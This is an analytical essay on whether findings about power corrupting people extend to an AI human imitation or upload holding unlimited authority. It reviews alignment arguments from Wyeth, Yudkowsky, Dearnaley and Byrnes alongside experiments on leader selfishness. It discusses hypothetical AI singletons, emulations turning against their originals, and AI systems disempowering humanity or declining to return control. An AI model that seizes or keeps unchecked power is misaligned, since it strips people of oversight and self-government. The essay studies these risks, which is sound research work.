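# Can research on human power be extended to unlimited authority?

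## The inference from small power to unlimited power

In an April 1887 letter to the historian Mandell Creighton, published in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, the English historian Lord Acton wrote a sentence that became a proverb: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Researchers have since studied the first half by giving people a little authority, or observing people who already have some, and recording what changes. No individual has held the absolute power described in the second half. Some proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would give great authority to a machine copy of a trusted person. Whether findings about the first half support the second has therefore become a practical question.

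Acton was arguing with Creighton about how historians should judge the dead, not reporting a measurement. Creighton wanted to give popes and kings a favourable presumption, but Acton wanted a presumption against holders of power, "increasing as the power increases". He thought historians had to make up for the "want of legal responsibility", which the editors at Hanover College, in their excerpt from Acton, explain as the lack of legal consequences in a ruler's lifetime. His examples were of rulers ordering crimes. If the reports he had heard were true, Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary Stuart, and William III told a minister to wipe out a Scottish clan.

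A toxicologist would draw a presumption that increases with power as a *dose-response curve*. The *dose* is the amount of power a person holds on some stated scale, such as the number of people he controls. The *response* is the resulting change in behaviour, such as how often a leader enriches himself at the group's expense. The curve gives the response at every dose. Suppose, with invented figures, that leaders of ten people keep 2 per cent of the common budget and leaders of a hundred keep 4 per cent. An estimate for a leader of fifty lies between these two observed points, but an estimate for a leader of eight billion is an *extrapolation*, a prediction outside the range of the data. The two figures do not determine that estimate, so it also requires an assumption about how the curve continues beyond them.

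Acton added such a rule without stating it. In the first half of his sentence, power "tends" to corrupt, which leaves room for exceptions and degrees. The second half drops "tends" and extends the claim to absolute power. "Absolutely" could mean that everyone with absolute power becomes corrupt, or that such a person becomes completely corrupt, but neither follows from the idea that corruption increases with power. Acton may have had in mind only the absolute monarchy of Louis XIV, who appears in his list of wicked men in authority along with Luther, Henry VIII and Cromwell. But those men ruled through other people, who could refuse or desert, and even Elizabeth, in Acton's own example, had to ask a gaoler. None of them held *unchecked power* in the strict sense, power that no other person or institution can veto, punish or remove, so the second half of Acton's sentence is a forecast when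 applied to that kind of power.

Acton's way of judging rulers would have made the more powerful look worse even if power did not corrupt them. In the rules for historians that follow the letter, he held that "the final judgment depends on the worst action." A king makes bigger decisions than a shopkeeper, so his worst one will usually do more harm, even if the two men have the same character and power has changed neither. Acton also thought great men were "almost always bad men" even when they had influence and no authority, and that office corrupted them further. He therefore attributed their badness to both the kind of person who rises and what the position then does to him, and only the second is an effect of power.

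The historian Herbert Butterfield, in a text hosted by the online library Eliohs, pointed out that Acton's thesis could excuse a historical figure as easily as condemn him. If the office corrupts whoever holds it, the holder deserves less of the blame, but choosing a better person for the office would not help much.

### The case for trusting a copy

A *human imitation* is an AI system built to act as a particular human, or humans in general, would act. Engineers could make one by copying a brain's structure in software, and the result is called an *emulation*, or upload. They could also train a system on records of human behaviour. Human imitations are attractive because nobody knows how to write good values into a machine, but some people seem to have good values already, and a faithful copy of one of them should have those values too.

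Cole Wyeth (2025) argues in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* that a less capable agent can sometimes rely on a more capable one to share its aims, and he offers brain emulation as an existence proof. If a person's brain were scanned and the copy run faster than the original, the result would be a more capable agent that still cares about the original's family, projects and survival. The evidence is largely introspective. Wyeth would not exploit his own emulation, and he does not think that as an emulation he would scheme against his original. He also suggests that emulation may be essentially the only way to get a smarter agent that is aligned with a given person.

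Wyeth distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the claim. "Weak upload sufficiency" means that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original, and Wyeth is confident that this is true. "Strong upload sufficiency" means that near-perfect alignment with the original is possible, which he believes is true of some people but not others. To illustrate the weak version, he imagines that the emulation of a randomly chosen, psychologically normal woman becomes a singleton, an agent with total power and no rivals. As long as the emulation has a comfortable virtual environment and secure hardware, he expects it to protect the woman, grant her privileges, and not want its successors to take her apart for raw material.

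Wyeth concedes that this could go wrong in several ways. Torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original, and so could running it 10,000 times faster than everything else until it goes insane. At that speed, the copy lives through 10,000 subjective years in one calendar year. Even a well-treated copy would drift, and would have to keep studying its original to remember what she wanted. He suspects that strong sufficiency decays into the weak kind, or worse, over a long enough time.

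The claim is also narrower than it looks. Wyeth does not believe in "human values" as a target and advocates aligning one AI with one person, so the singleton example covers only how the emulation treats its original, not how it treats the other eight billion people. Wyeth does not want a singleton and would like to live in a world of many competing emulations, where the rest could restrain any that turned out vicious.

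### Two verdicts on handing over the keys

The best-known expression of trust in imitations of humans comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer with a reputation for pessimism. His 2018 *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* criticised a plan by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to assemble a powerful system out of many weaker, human-like agents. Yudkowsky thought the plan would fail, but he liked the idea of imitating a human exactly. Training by reward produces whatever scores well, and a high score cannot rule out unwanted extra behaviour. In his example, a test can confirm that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to confirm that the program is not also manipulating the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of a human avoids this problem because its outputs have only the properties that the human's outputs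 would have. In his words, it has "exactly the same alignment properties as the human".

Yudkowsky was willing to call two people, Christiano and Carl Shulman, "reasonably aligned". He was "pretty much okay" with somebody giving them "the keys to the universe", because he expected "that the keys will later be handed back".

The last part matters because it means Yudkowsky was describing temporary power. The holder would have to choose to return the keys when nobody could make him, so the proviso is itself a prediction about conduct under unchecked power. Yudkowsky does not defend that prediction. His doubts in the same piece are about imitation. He argues that imitating the Go master Shusaku so well that a scholar could not tell the difference is harder than beating him, and that a machine able to imitate a person exactly would probably have to be a dangerous superintelligence already. Christiano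 agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach did not depend on it.

Some readers find the remark about the keys obviously right, while others reply with Acton's dictum. Roger Dearnaley applies the dictum to uploads in a series of posts on AI and ethics, which he and Seth Herd discuss in *After Alignment*. He flatly rejects the upload plan, arguing that human uploads are not aligned because humans are not aligned with one another. Having human desires does not make someone serve other people's desires, and he points to the existence of locks and police as evidence. He cites Stalin and thinks that only a tiny share of autocrats have been anything like well aligned with their citizens' welfare, though he allows that autocrats may be a biased sample. In his view, giving even a very moral person superhuman abilities risks creating a micromanaging autocrat.

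Competition makes things worse in his account. An upload that had raised its IQ to 1,000 would still be helpless before a Stalin who had reached 10,000. Dearnaley would therefore want an aligned superintelligence, smarter than any upload, to police them all, and he rates uploading without one as more dangerous than AI without uploading. (Herd has defended the opposite thesis about what unchecked power does to people.)

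Part of this disagreement is about whom the copy is supposed to serve. Wyeth's emulation has to care for its original, but Dearnaley is asking how it would treat everyone else, and Wyeth promises very little about that. Dearnaley's conflict with Yudkowsky is more direct, because both are predicting what a person would do to the rest of humanity if nobody could stop him. Yudkowsky had only seen Christiano's character when Christiano had very little power over anybody, so trusting him with the universe assumes that his character would stay the same as his power grew. Dearnaley extrapolates from the record of autocrats that people behave worse as they gain power. Neither has observed anyone with unlimited power, and the trusting view has to justify its extrapolation just as much as the suspicious one does.

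The same dispute arises over plans that don't copy a particular person. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) considers giving an AI system something like the human drives behind kindness: pleasure in other people's happiness and pleasure in their approval. Byrnes then argues both sides of whether decent conduct would collapse under extreme imbalances of power. His pessimist, who quotes Acton, thinks the wish for approval secures cooperation among people of comparable power, who can catch and shame one another, but would stop working for an agent nobody could catch. His optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had "plenty of power for 30 years" in Singapore and, in Byrnes's judgment, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that people can be honest because they take pride in it, which does not depend on the risk of exposure. Byrnes ends up thinking that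 some motives do survive such imbalances, but that "it's not automatic".

How much the answer matters depends on what developers intend to build. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith (2025) accepts that human-like motivations with even minor flaws are a problem in a system that pursues long-term outcomes extremely hard, but replies that nobody needs to build such a system. On that view, the inference from small power to unlimited power is a reason against designs that give a human-like agent final authority, and applies much less to an assistant whose overseers can still correct it.

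### The argument in five premises

Anyone who answers Yudkowsky with Acton's dictum is relying on more than the dictum. Written out, the argument has five premises.

1. **In the observed range, more power makes people more self-serving.** This fails if careful studies find no such rise, or find that power makes people generous about as often as it makes them selfish.
2. **This is an effect of power and not of who obtains it.** This fails if selfish people are simply better at getting power, and a person who receives it by lot stays as he was.
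3. **Beyond the observed range the effect keeps its direction and does not fade.** This fails if the curve turns back toward zero, or below it, at higher doses.
4. **The same causes operate there.** This fails if there is a *qualitative break*, a point beyond which different causes govern behaviour, perhaps because the holder no longer has any rival to fear.
5. **A human imitation inherits those causes.** This fails if the copy lacks the drives responsible, either because its builders left them out or because the copying missed them.

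The conclusion is that a human imitation with unlimited authority would serve itself at the expense of the people under it.

Laboratory experiments bear mainly on the first two premises, because an experimenter can assign power at random and so separate the effect of holding it from the character of those who seek it. If the harm comes only from who seeks power, Yudkowsky's procedure of naming the right people is sound in principle, and the only difficulty is identifying them. But if holding power makes people worse, choosing good people offers much less protection.

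The third premise does not require the response to keep growing forever. It still holds if there is a *ceiling effect*, where the response stops growing although the dose keeps rising. In that case, the conclusion is milder, since the all-powerful copy takes about as large a share for itself as a corrupt minister would, though of a vastly larger total.

The fourth premise is also distinct from the third. Unlimited power might corrupt through some cause that never operates in an office or a laboratory. The forecast would then be correct, but the studies would not be evidence for it. Citing them as evidence therefore requires the fourth premise.

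The fifth premise is awkward for the defenders of copying. They argue that the copy is safe because it has exactly the properties of the person. But if the person has a tendency to go bad under great power, the copy will have it too, and that tendency may never have shown because the person never had such power. A more exact copy therefore makes the fifth premise more secure. This problem is less serious for Byrnes than for Wyeth or Yudkowsky because he does not want a faithful copy. He would leave out the human drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights, but then no existing person's record could show that the resulting mind is trustworthy.

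## What counts as more power

Every premise of the argument depends on being able to say that one person has more power than another. Power has no unit like the milligrams a toxicologist uses to measure a dose, and the way researchers define power makes it doubtful that it could have one.

In *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis review definitions of power from psychology and management research and reduce them to "having the discretion and the means to asymmetrically enforce one's will over others". Discretion is the range of actions a power-holder may take without anyone's consent. The means are whatever makes other people go along, such as money, punishment, expertise or charisma. Many psychologists define power more narrowly, as control over resources that other people value. Sturm and Antonakis object that this leaves out charismatic leaders, who can change what their followers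 do without paying or threatening them.

Under this definition, a person can have more power by having more options or more people to use them on. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues varied the two separately in an experiment (*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*).

Sturm and Antonakis also distinguish power *over* people, which means getting them to do what one wants, from power *to* produce the effects one intends. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who has power over his players because he decides how they train and who plays where. This does not disempower them, because they consent to it and benefit from it. Someone can also have a great deal of power to act without commanding anybody. Bales describes a future in which AI systems make the decisions that shape civilisation and humanity loses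 its influence over those decisions, which could happen without anyone receiving an order. Research on how power changes people is mostly about power over others, so it mostly does not cover an agent that needs nobody's obedience, however much or little power that agent has.

Researchers also have to measure power separately from its use. If a dictator counted as more powerful because he had killed more people, power and cruelty would rise together by definition, and researchers could not test whether one causes the other. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, makes a related point about states. The United States failed to get its way in Vietnam in the 1960s, but few people would say that North Vietnam was the more powerful country. The dose is therefore what the holder could do, and what he does is part of the response.

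### Six dimensions

The *number of people affected* is how many people's lives the holder's decisions can change. People are not always interchangeable, which complicates what looks like the easiest dimension to measure. The political scientist Dahl points out in *The Concept of Power* that getting 49 undergraduates to support a policy is hardly equivalent to getting 49 senators to do so.

The second dimension is discretion, which can vary greatly within one job. For example, a head of government who can dismiss a minister at will may still need a vote in parliament to change a tax.

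*Severity* is the most that the holder can help or harm each person. It can fall while the number of people rises. In one of Bendahan and colleagues' experiments, a lone follower lost 60 points if the leader chose a selfish option, while three followers lost 20 each from the same option.

*Freedom from accountability* is the degree to which the holder's power is unchecked. Political scientists measure something close to this in the Polity IV Project, which codes how each country is governed each year and includes a seven-point scale of the limits on the chief executive. According to the project's *Dataset Users' Manual*, coders look for "accountability groups" such as legislatures, ruling parties, councils of nobles, courts and armies. At 7, these groups have at least as much authority as the executive in most areas. At 1, which the manual labels "Unlimited Authority", the executive may ignore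 the constitution, rule by decree, or call and dismiss the legislature at will.

*Security and duration* cover how likely the holder is to lose his power and how long he will otherwise keep it. *Secure power* is power that its holder cannot lose and need not defend. The Polity scale deliberately leaves out security. Its coders count only regular limitations and disregard irregular ones, such as the threat of a coup or an assassination, so a ruler with no institutional check on him can still be in constant danger. The manual allows for duration in one case. Coders do not record a change to unlimited authority if a legislature grants the executive unlimited power for an emergency and the executive gives it up afterwards. Yudkowsky's loan of the keys to the universe would count as this kind of emergency power if the holder returned them.

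The last dimension is *decisions per unit of time*, meaning choices that the holder makes himself. A ruler can delegate, and his officials may then make thousands of decisions a day in his name, but they use their own judgement and have their own interests. A software agent could raise the rate without delegating, either by running faster or by running many copies at once. (Bales notes that it is unclear how to count AI systems, and whether many operating together are separate systems or threads of one.)

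The table gives rough positions for five holders. The laboratory leader is one of Bendahan and colleagues' participants. The agent is the extreme case, with authority over the whole world and no overseer. "Outside" means beyond anything a human holder has had.

| | Laboratory leader, three followers | Chief executive | Elected head of government | Twentieth-century dictator | Hypothetical agent |
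|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 3 | Up to about 2 million employees | Up to 1.4 billion (India) | Up to about 900 million (Mao's China) | **Outside**, but only about sixfold: 8 billion |
| Discretion | 3 or 4 ways to divide money | Hiring, pay and investment, within the law | Wide in some fields, narrow where others must agree | Almost anything his officials will carry out | **Outside**: anything technically possible, with no need for human helpers |
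| Severity for each person | A few dollars | Loss of a livelihood | Prison or war; in some countries, nuclear attack | Torture and death | **Mostly inside**: dictators could already do this |
| Freedom from accountability | Nearly complete within the game | Low: board, shareholders, courts | Low: voters, legislature, courts | Nearly complete | **Barely outside**: complete |
| Security and duration | Safe, but over within the session | Years; the board can dismiss him | Years; ends with a term or a lost majority | Often for life, under threat of a coup | **Outside**: possibly permanent, with no rival |
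| Decisions per unit of time | A few per session | Human pace | Human pace | Human pace | **Far outside**: possibly thousands of times human pace |

The agent is furthest from human experience in its speed. Wyeth's worst case was an emulation running 10,000 times faster than everything around it, and no ruler has ever thought that much faster than another. Authority does not give a human more time to think. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, estimates that a missile from Russia would take roughly thirty minutes to reach the continental United States. Officers would spend part of that time detecting and confirming the attack, leaving the president a few moments to choose a response.

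Accountability is very different because it has a minimum, which is not being accountable at all. Some rulers have come close to that, so there is historical evidence about almost unaccountable power, although even a ruler at the bottom of the Polity scale depends on officials who might refuse an order. Laboratory experiments also provide evidence. In the study by Bendahan and colleagues, leaders were anonymous and their followers had no say, so within the game a student dividing a few dollars was less accountable than any prime minister. However, the student could choose only from the options the researchers had written.

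All of humanity is only about six times the largest population anyone has governed, since India's prime minister governs about 1.4 billion people. That is more than 400 million times as many as the three followers of a leader in the laboratory. Human rulers have therefore already covered most of the proportional increase in the number of people between the laboratory and the agent.

Dictators have already tortured and killed people, so an agent would exceed them in severity only if it could do something worse, such as keeping people alive to suffer indefinitely. It could exceed them by more in duration, because software, unlike human rulers, does not have to age and die.

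### Why the dimensions do not add up

Dahl showed how to measure power exactly in a very simple case. Take one holder, one other person and one possible response. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the person responds if the holder acts, and *p*₂ the probability that he responds anyway. The amount of power is then

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

In Dahl's example, a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 per cent, so the professor's power over his holiday reading is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The subtraction matters because people may obey an order to do what they would have done anyway, as when a man on a street corner orders motorists to drive on the right.

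Power is harder to compare when the people and the responses differ. Dahl could make ten students turn up for a Friday afternoon examination almost without fail. The New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought the question of which had more power had no answer, because no single scale validly combines the range of responses, the number of people and the change in probability.

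He and two colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they studied the United States Senate. They used votes from 1946 to 1954 to rank 34 senators by how much whether a bill passed depended on each man's vote, once for foreign policy and once for taxation and the economy. Walter George was in the top group in both rankings. Harry Byrd and Eugene Millikin were in the top group on taxation and the economy but in the bottom group on foreign policy. Whether Byrd was a powerful senator therefore depends on the subject.

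One holder clearly has a higher dose than another if he is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. But this rule doesn't settle every case. If the six dimensions were unrelated and never tied, two holders picked at random would each have an even chance of being ahead on any one of them, so the probability that the same holder was ahead on all six would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent. In reality the dimensions tend to go together, so the rule works more often than that. It still can't rank the elected head and the dictator in the table, because India's prime minister governs more people than Mao did, but Mao was far less accountable.

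Scoring each dimension and adding up the scores would give a result that depends on the weights. Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that a cult leader gets 1 for the number of people and 9 for severity, while a chief executive gets 5 and 3. With equal weights, the cult leader is ahead by 10 to 8. If the number of people counts double, the chief executive is ahead by 13 to 11, although neither has gained or lost anything. Kitchen makes the same criticism of indices that rank countries by overall power. Nigeria's measured economy grew by 89 per cent overnight in 2014, when its statisticians revised their methods, which would have made the country almost twice as powerful under some of the formulas that analysts use.

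Perhaps the weights need not be arbitrary. Researchers could choose the ones that best predict how power holders behave, so that a dimension gets a large weight if changing it changes behavior a lot. I think this is the best reply to Dahl, but it works only for dimensions on which the people studied differ.

 All of them think at roughly human speed, so no data can supply a weight for speed.

The agent in the table passes the safe test. It equals or exceeds every human holder on every dimension, so its dose is higher than any of theirs. But the test doesn't show how much higher, which a dose-response curve requires. The ranking also holds only for the extreme agent. An AI system that ran a thousand times faster than its overseers, but which they could still switch off, would be much faster than Stalin but also much more accountable, so by this test neither would have the higher dose.

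### Three hard cases

In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the written policy to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president does not need the agreement of Congress or military leaders, and neither can overrule the order. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, which gives them some room to refuse. With this one power, a president can do more harm to more people than any dictator without nuclear weapons could.

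The same president cannot raise a tax alone and leaves office on a fixed date. The Polity manual lists the United States as a country where constraints on the executive approach parity, close to the most constrained end of its scale. A single score for the president's discretion would be inaccurate for both nuclear war and the budget, because it would average near-total freedom over the first with very little over the second.

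A cult leader might have total control of fifty people, deciding what they eat, whom they marry and when they sleep. In Dahl's terms, *M* is close to 1 for almost anything he might ask of any of them, whereas a president who appeals to the Senate may shift the odds of a vote by a few points. The cult leader may also have shaped what his followers want. *Redefining power in social psychology* (Bettache, Travaglino and Beattie, 2025) calls this "invisible" power, which leads people to accept or even support arrangements that harm them. The cult leader controls more of each person's life, but the president has power over hundreds of millions more people. Cults are reasonable evidence about the depth of control under unlimited authority, but fifty followers reveal little about what happens when the number grows.

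An absolute monarch who fears assassination has insecure power, even though no council or court can check it. He may reign for forty years or be dead within the week, while an elected leader is safer from day to day but knows roughly when his time in office will end. How insecurity affects a ruler's motives is a separate question, but a monarch's insecurity means that his record of cruelty cannot simply be treated as evidence of how an agent with nothing to fear would act.

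Absolute monarchs also controlled less than their titles suggest. According to the Polity manual, most social and economic life lay outside the state's control before the American and French revolutions. A modern elected government can tax and regulate its citizens in ways that a king with no parliament could not.

### Feeling powerful and being powerful

All six dimensions describe being powerful, and an observer could in principle record each without asking the holder how he feels. Security is the easiest to confuse with a feeling, but here it means the monarch's actual chance of being murdered, which can differ from how afraid he is. He may be terrified even though his guards are loyal, or feel safe after they have betrayed him.

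Psychologists often study the feeling of power instead. Bettache and colleagues distinguish a person's habitual sense of power, current level of power, and experience of gaining or losing it. They leave open how such experiences relate to the person's objective position. Sturm and Antonakis describe experiments that activate the idea of power by having people unscramble sentences containing words related to it. This may well change how people behave, but it gives them no followers, new options or protection from punishment, so it doesn't increase their power on any of the six dimensions.

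## What experiments found at low levels of power

The first premise is that people become more self-serving as they gain power, at least within the range anyone has observed. Testing this requires giving people real control over others and recording what they do with it. The psychologist David Kipnis came close to this in 1972. He had 28 business students supervise a simulated task and told half of them they held institutional powers, such as giving raises and transferring workers. These supervisors made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in 32 of them, or 16 per cent. Supervisors without the powers relied on persuasion every time.

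The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the second group could only use persuasion. Using a power is also different from abusing it, since a manager can give somebody a raise without being selfish. Kipnis did find that the powers changed what supervisors thought of their workers and of their own performance. He theorized that power corrupts by inflating self-esteem, but self-esteem did not rise in his experiment, as Mead, Baumeister and colleagues point out in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*. In a small pilot study that later repeated the exercise, supervisors hardly used their powers.

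### Dividing money in a Swiss business school

Bendahan and colleagues ran a better test using a version of the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the others have to accept the result. In their first experiment, the researchers randomly picked 162 of 478 students from three classes as leaders. Each leader had either one or three followers in the same room and made a single choice, without knowing which people there it would affect.

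By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190, with 100 points worth $5.60. The leader could instead give everyone 210 points. A third option gave the leader 50 extra points and took a total of 60 from the followers. The researchers called this option "antisocial", but not in front of the students. Half the leaders also had a "very antisocial" option, which gave the leader 150 extra points and took a total of 180 from the followers. Under both antisocial options, the followers lost six points for every five the leader gained, so the group's total fell.

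In the researchers' statistical model, a leader with one follower and three options had a 39 per cent probability of choosing selfishly. Adding two followers raised this to 61 per cent, adding the fourth option instead raised it to 59 per cent, and adding both raised it to 78 per cent. The researchers randomly assigned who led and how much power each leader had, so the rise cannot be due to selfish people seeking the stronger positions. But about two in five leaders took the extra money even in the weakest position, so much of the selfishness was there before the researchers added any power.

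The second experiment was longer and set a norm that leaders could break. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked the participants what a responsible leader should do. About 81 per cent chose the default, 16 per cent the equal split and 3 per cent the antisocial option. The researchers announced these results to everybody. Each of the 168 leaders then made fifteen decisions, in three stages of five rounds. All of them began with one follower and three options. These conditions stayed the same for 96 leaders, while the other 72 received two more followers in the second stage and the very antisocial option in the third.

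Among leaders who had rejected the antisocial option in the poll, 19 per cent of those with high power never chose selfishly in the last two stages, compared with 47 per cent of those with low power. Some of this gap may have existed before the high-power group gained its extra power. In the first stage, when all the leaders had the same choices, the future high-power group already had a modelled 20 per cent chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds, compared with 14 per cent for the others. Comparing how the groups changed is therefore more informative. The high-power group's chance rose from 20 to 25 and then to 39 per cent, while the low-power group's went from 14 to 13 and then to 15 per cent.

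About three-quarters of that rise came with the fourth option. The increase from one follower to three was small and could plausibly be due to chance (p = .06). In the first experiment, however, extra followers had mattered as much as the extra option.

Extra power increased honest leaders' selfish choices about as much as anyone else's, although Bendahan and colleagues had expected honest people to resist it. Participants had completed a personality questionnaire with an honesty scale seven weeks before the experiment. Leaders who scored high on that scale made fewer selfish choices at first, so choosing them was still better than choosing at random. But their good behaviour at low power did not show that more power would affect them less, which is a problem for a plan that relies on finding a trustworthy person.

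The effect of power on the growth of selfish choices was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone, after controlling for sex. Mead and colleagues found a similar pattern using another method. They told some of their 206 participants that they would be the boss of a group task and divide up the rewards, and told the rest that everyone would have equal control. Being told they would be the boss made participants with high testosterone feel more entitled to special treatment and more willing, on a questionnaire, to misuse power, but had no detectable effect on those with low testosterone.

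The two results do not match exactly. In the Swiss experiment, power also affected low-testosterone leaders, but less. Mead and colleagues also compared each participant's testosterone with that of others of the same sex. Bendahan and colleagues reject this method because it treats a high-testosterone woman like a high-testosterone man, although his level is several times hers. Still, if the effect of power depends on hormones, that would matter for the fifth premise, that a human imitation inherits the causes of corruption. A system trained on someone's writing has no testosterone, though it might reproduce habits that testosterone helped to form.

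### Cheaper victims and larger prizes

Extra followers and extra options gave the leaders more power, but they also changed how much a selfish choice hurt each follower. The antisocial option took 60 points from a lone follower but only 20 from each of three followers, and the leader gained 50 either way. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have thought they were doing less harm to each person, "which they veritably are".

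Suppose a leader's rule is never to make any one person lose more than she herself gains. With one follower, she rejects the antisocial option because the follower would lose 60 and she would gain only 50. With three followers, she accepts it because each would lose only 20 and she would still gain 50. She would appear to become selfish as her power grew, although her rule had not changed.

The fourth option has a different problem. It let the leader gain 150 points ($8.40), while the other selfish option offered 50 ($2.80). Some people will break a norm for eight dollars but not for three, and only the fourth option gave them the chance to do so. It also added a second selfish choice to the menu. Someone who picked at random would choose selfishly one time in three with three options and two times in four with four, an increase of 17 percentage points. The students presumably didn't pick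 at random, but any who were careless or undecided would have raised the rate of selfish choices when the fourth option was available.

The two problems combine in the condition with the most power. There, each follower lost 60 points if the leader made the very antisocial choice. The single follower in the condition with the least power lost the same amount if the leader made the antisocial choice, but that leader gained only a third as much.

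The researchers suggest that power dulls the discomfort of breaking a norm, but they did not measure discomfort, and a mixture of leaders with fixed rules and fixed prices could produce the same figures. They defend their design by comparing it to officials who steal public money, where each taxpayer loses little but the total is enormous. That comparison is a fair defense if the question is what powerful people will do. Unlimited authority would also combine small losses for each victim with large gains for the taker, since an agent that took one cent from each of eight billion people would have $80 million.

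The difference matters more to someone choosing a person to copy. If power changes people's characters, knowing someone's character beforehand is of limited use. If it only offers them more for the same conduct, some people may refuse any offer, but they are hard to identify with experiments that can afford to offer only eight dollars.

### The same game with moral dilemmas

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated the one-choice experiment at another European university, with the same points and the same four conditions. They added a test of moral reasoning. After reading how much power they would have, but before dividing any money, the leaders worked through three dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. They rated and ranked the considerations that mattered to their decisions. Their score was the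 percentage of weight they gave to principles like justice and the common good, rather than to self-interest, approval or obedience to rules.

Leaders with three followers scored about 6.6 points lower on moral reasoning than leaders with one, when the average was 39. The difference is about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals typically differ). This result is odd because the dilemmas had nothing to do with the followers or the money. The leaders with three followers did not choose more selfishly, though. With the fourth option, leaders made more selfish choices, but their moral reasoning did not clearly change.

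The table compares the two experiments. The percentages for Bendahan and colleagues are the model's predictions, and those for Giurge and colleagues come from counts of the 149 leaders they kept in their analysis.

| Followers | Options | Most the leader can gain (points) | Cost of that choice to each follower (points) | Selfish choices: Bendahan and colleagues | Selfish choices: Giurge and colleagues |
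|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50 | 60 | 39% | 24% (10 of 42) |
| 3 | 3 | 50 | 20 | 61% | 26% (9 of 34) |
| 1 | 4 | 150 | 180 | 59% | 53% (23 of 43) |
| 3 | 4 | 150 | 60 | 78% | 47% (14 of 30) |

The counts are more useful here than the researchers' own measure of self-interest, which ranked the equal split as more selfish than the default. The counts show that the extra option had a large effect and extra followers had none. Giurge and colleagues report "suggestive evidence" that followers increase selfishness indirectly, by lowering moral reasoning. But it is hard to give this evidence much weight, because it comes from an exploratory analysis done after their original model had fitted the data poorly, and because leaders with three followers were no more selfish overall.

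The effect of the fourth option is also somewhat uncertain. Giurge and colleagues had left out fourteen leaders whose sessions were too small for real anonymity. When they included these leaders, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that leaders may be less willing to take money from followers they can identify.

Together, the two studies support the premise for discretion, with the reservation about larger prizes. The evidence for the number of followers is much weaker, because that effect was strong in one test, marginal in another and absent in a third. This makes extrapolation harder, since the number of followers is the only one of the two variables with a natural scale from a laboratory group to all of humanity.

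### What hundreds of studies add up to

Most research on power does not use this game. Much of it starts from the *approach-inhibition theory of power*, which the psychologists Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed in 2003. Powerful people encounter more rewards and fewer threats than other people, because they control resources and few people can interfere with them. According to the theory, they therefore pay more attention to rewards, feel more positive emotion, think more automatically and act with less restraint. People without power depend on others and are easier to punish, so they watch for threats, feel more fear and distress, deliberate more and hold back.

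Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025), in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, tested these predictions with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. The analysis covered 1,712 effect sizes from 813 separate samples, with 269,534 participants. They found good support for the theory. Power is more strongly associated with approach than with a lack of inhibition, and it appears to influence behaviour mainly through emotion.

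This large body of evidence supports a different claim from the first premise. Uninhibited people act on their impulses, which may be generous. Sabey makes the same point in a W. P. Carey School of Business article, *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), which compares power to caffeine because it "enhances or ignites what would normally be there". In the studies he reviewed, powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive, take risks and sexually harass people. Supporting the first premise would require evidence that separates the bad conduct from the good.

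Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, made that separation in a smaller meta-analysis of 154 papers. Their category of "negative approach" includes dishonesty, aggression, corruption and self-serving behaviour, which is close to the premise. Its correlation with power was .19 (.11 before correcting for unreliable measurement), on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Power correlated slightly more strongly, at .21, with good kinds of approach, such as innovation and sharing knowledge.

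A correlation of .19 is small. If power and bad conduct both follow a bell curve, someone with more power than average has about a 56 per cent chance of also behaving worse than average, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The correlation also varies a lot between settings. Wei and Jiao estimate that its true value lies between −.17 and .51 in 80 per cent of them, which implies that more powerful people tend to behave better in roughly a quarter of all settings.

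Their figures for real positions are lower still. They distinguish objective power, such as a person's rank in an organisation, from subjective power, the feeling of being powerful. Subjective power correlated at .23 with approach behaviour of all kinds, good and bad, and objective power at only .09. Only objective power counts towards the dose, so most of the measured effect comes from something else, although holding a position does tend to make people feel powerful.

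People who felt powerful showed less inhibition, as the theory predicts, but people who held high positions unexpectedly showed slightly more (a correlation of .09, from only five samples). Wei and Jiao propose that objective power reduces inhibition by making people feel powerful, but that some people hold power without noticing it and may become more cautious. The analysis also counts helping, donating and self-sacrifice as inhibition, along with silence and withdrawal, so more inhibition among managers could mean that they are timid or that they are kind.

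*Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior* (Zhang and Wei, 2024), a further meta-analysis, covers plainly unethical conduct. It combined 132 samples and found that people with more power behave less ethically, while people with more status, meaning respect from others, behave more ethically. A person can have one without the other. Kellogg School (2011) describes an experiment on this by Fast, Halevy and Galinsky, who argue that people in powerful roles that nobody respects are prone to demean those under them. An office usually brings both power and status, so studies of managers may understate the effect of power alone. Wei worked on both meta-analyses, and they probably draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement should not count as two separate confirmations.

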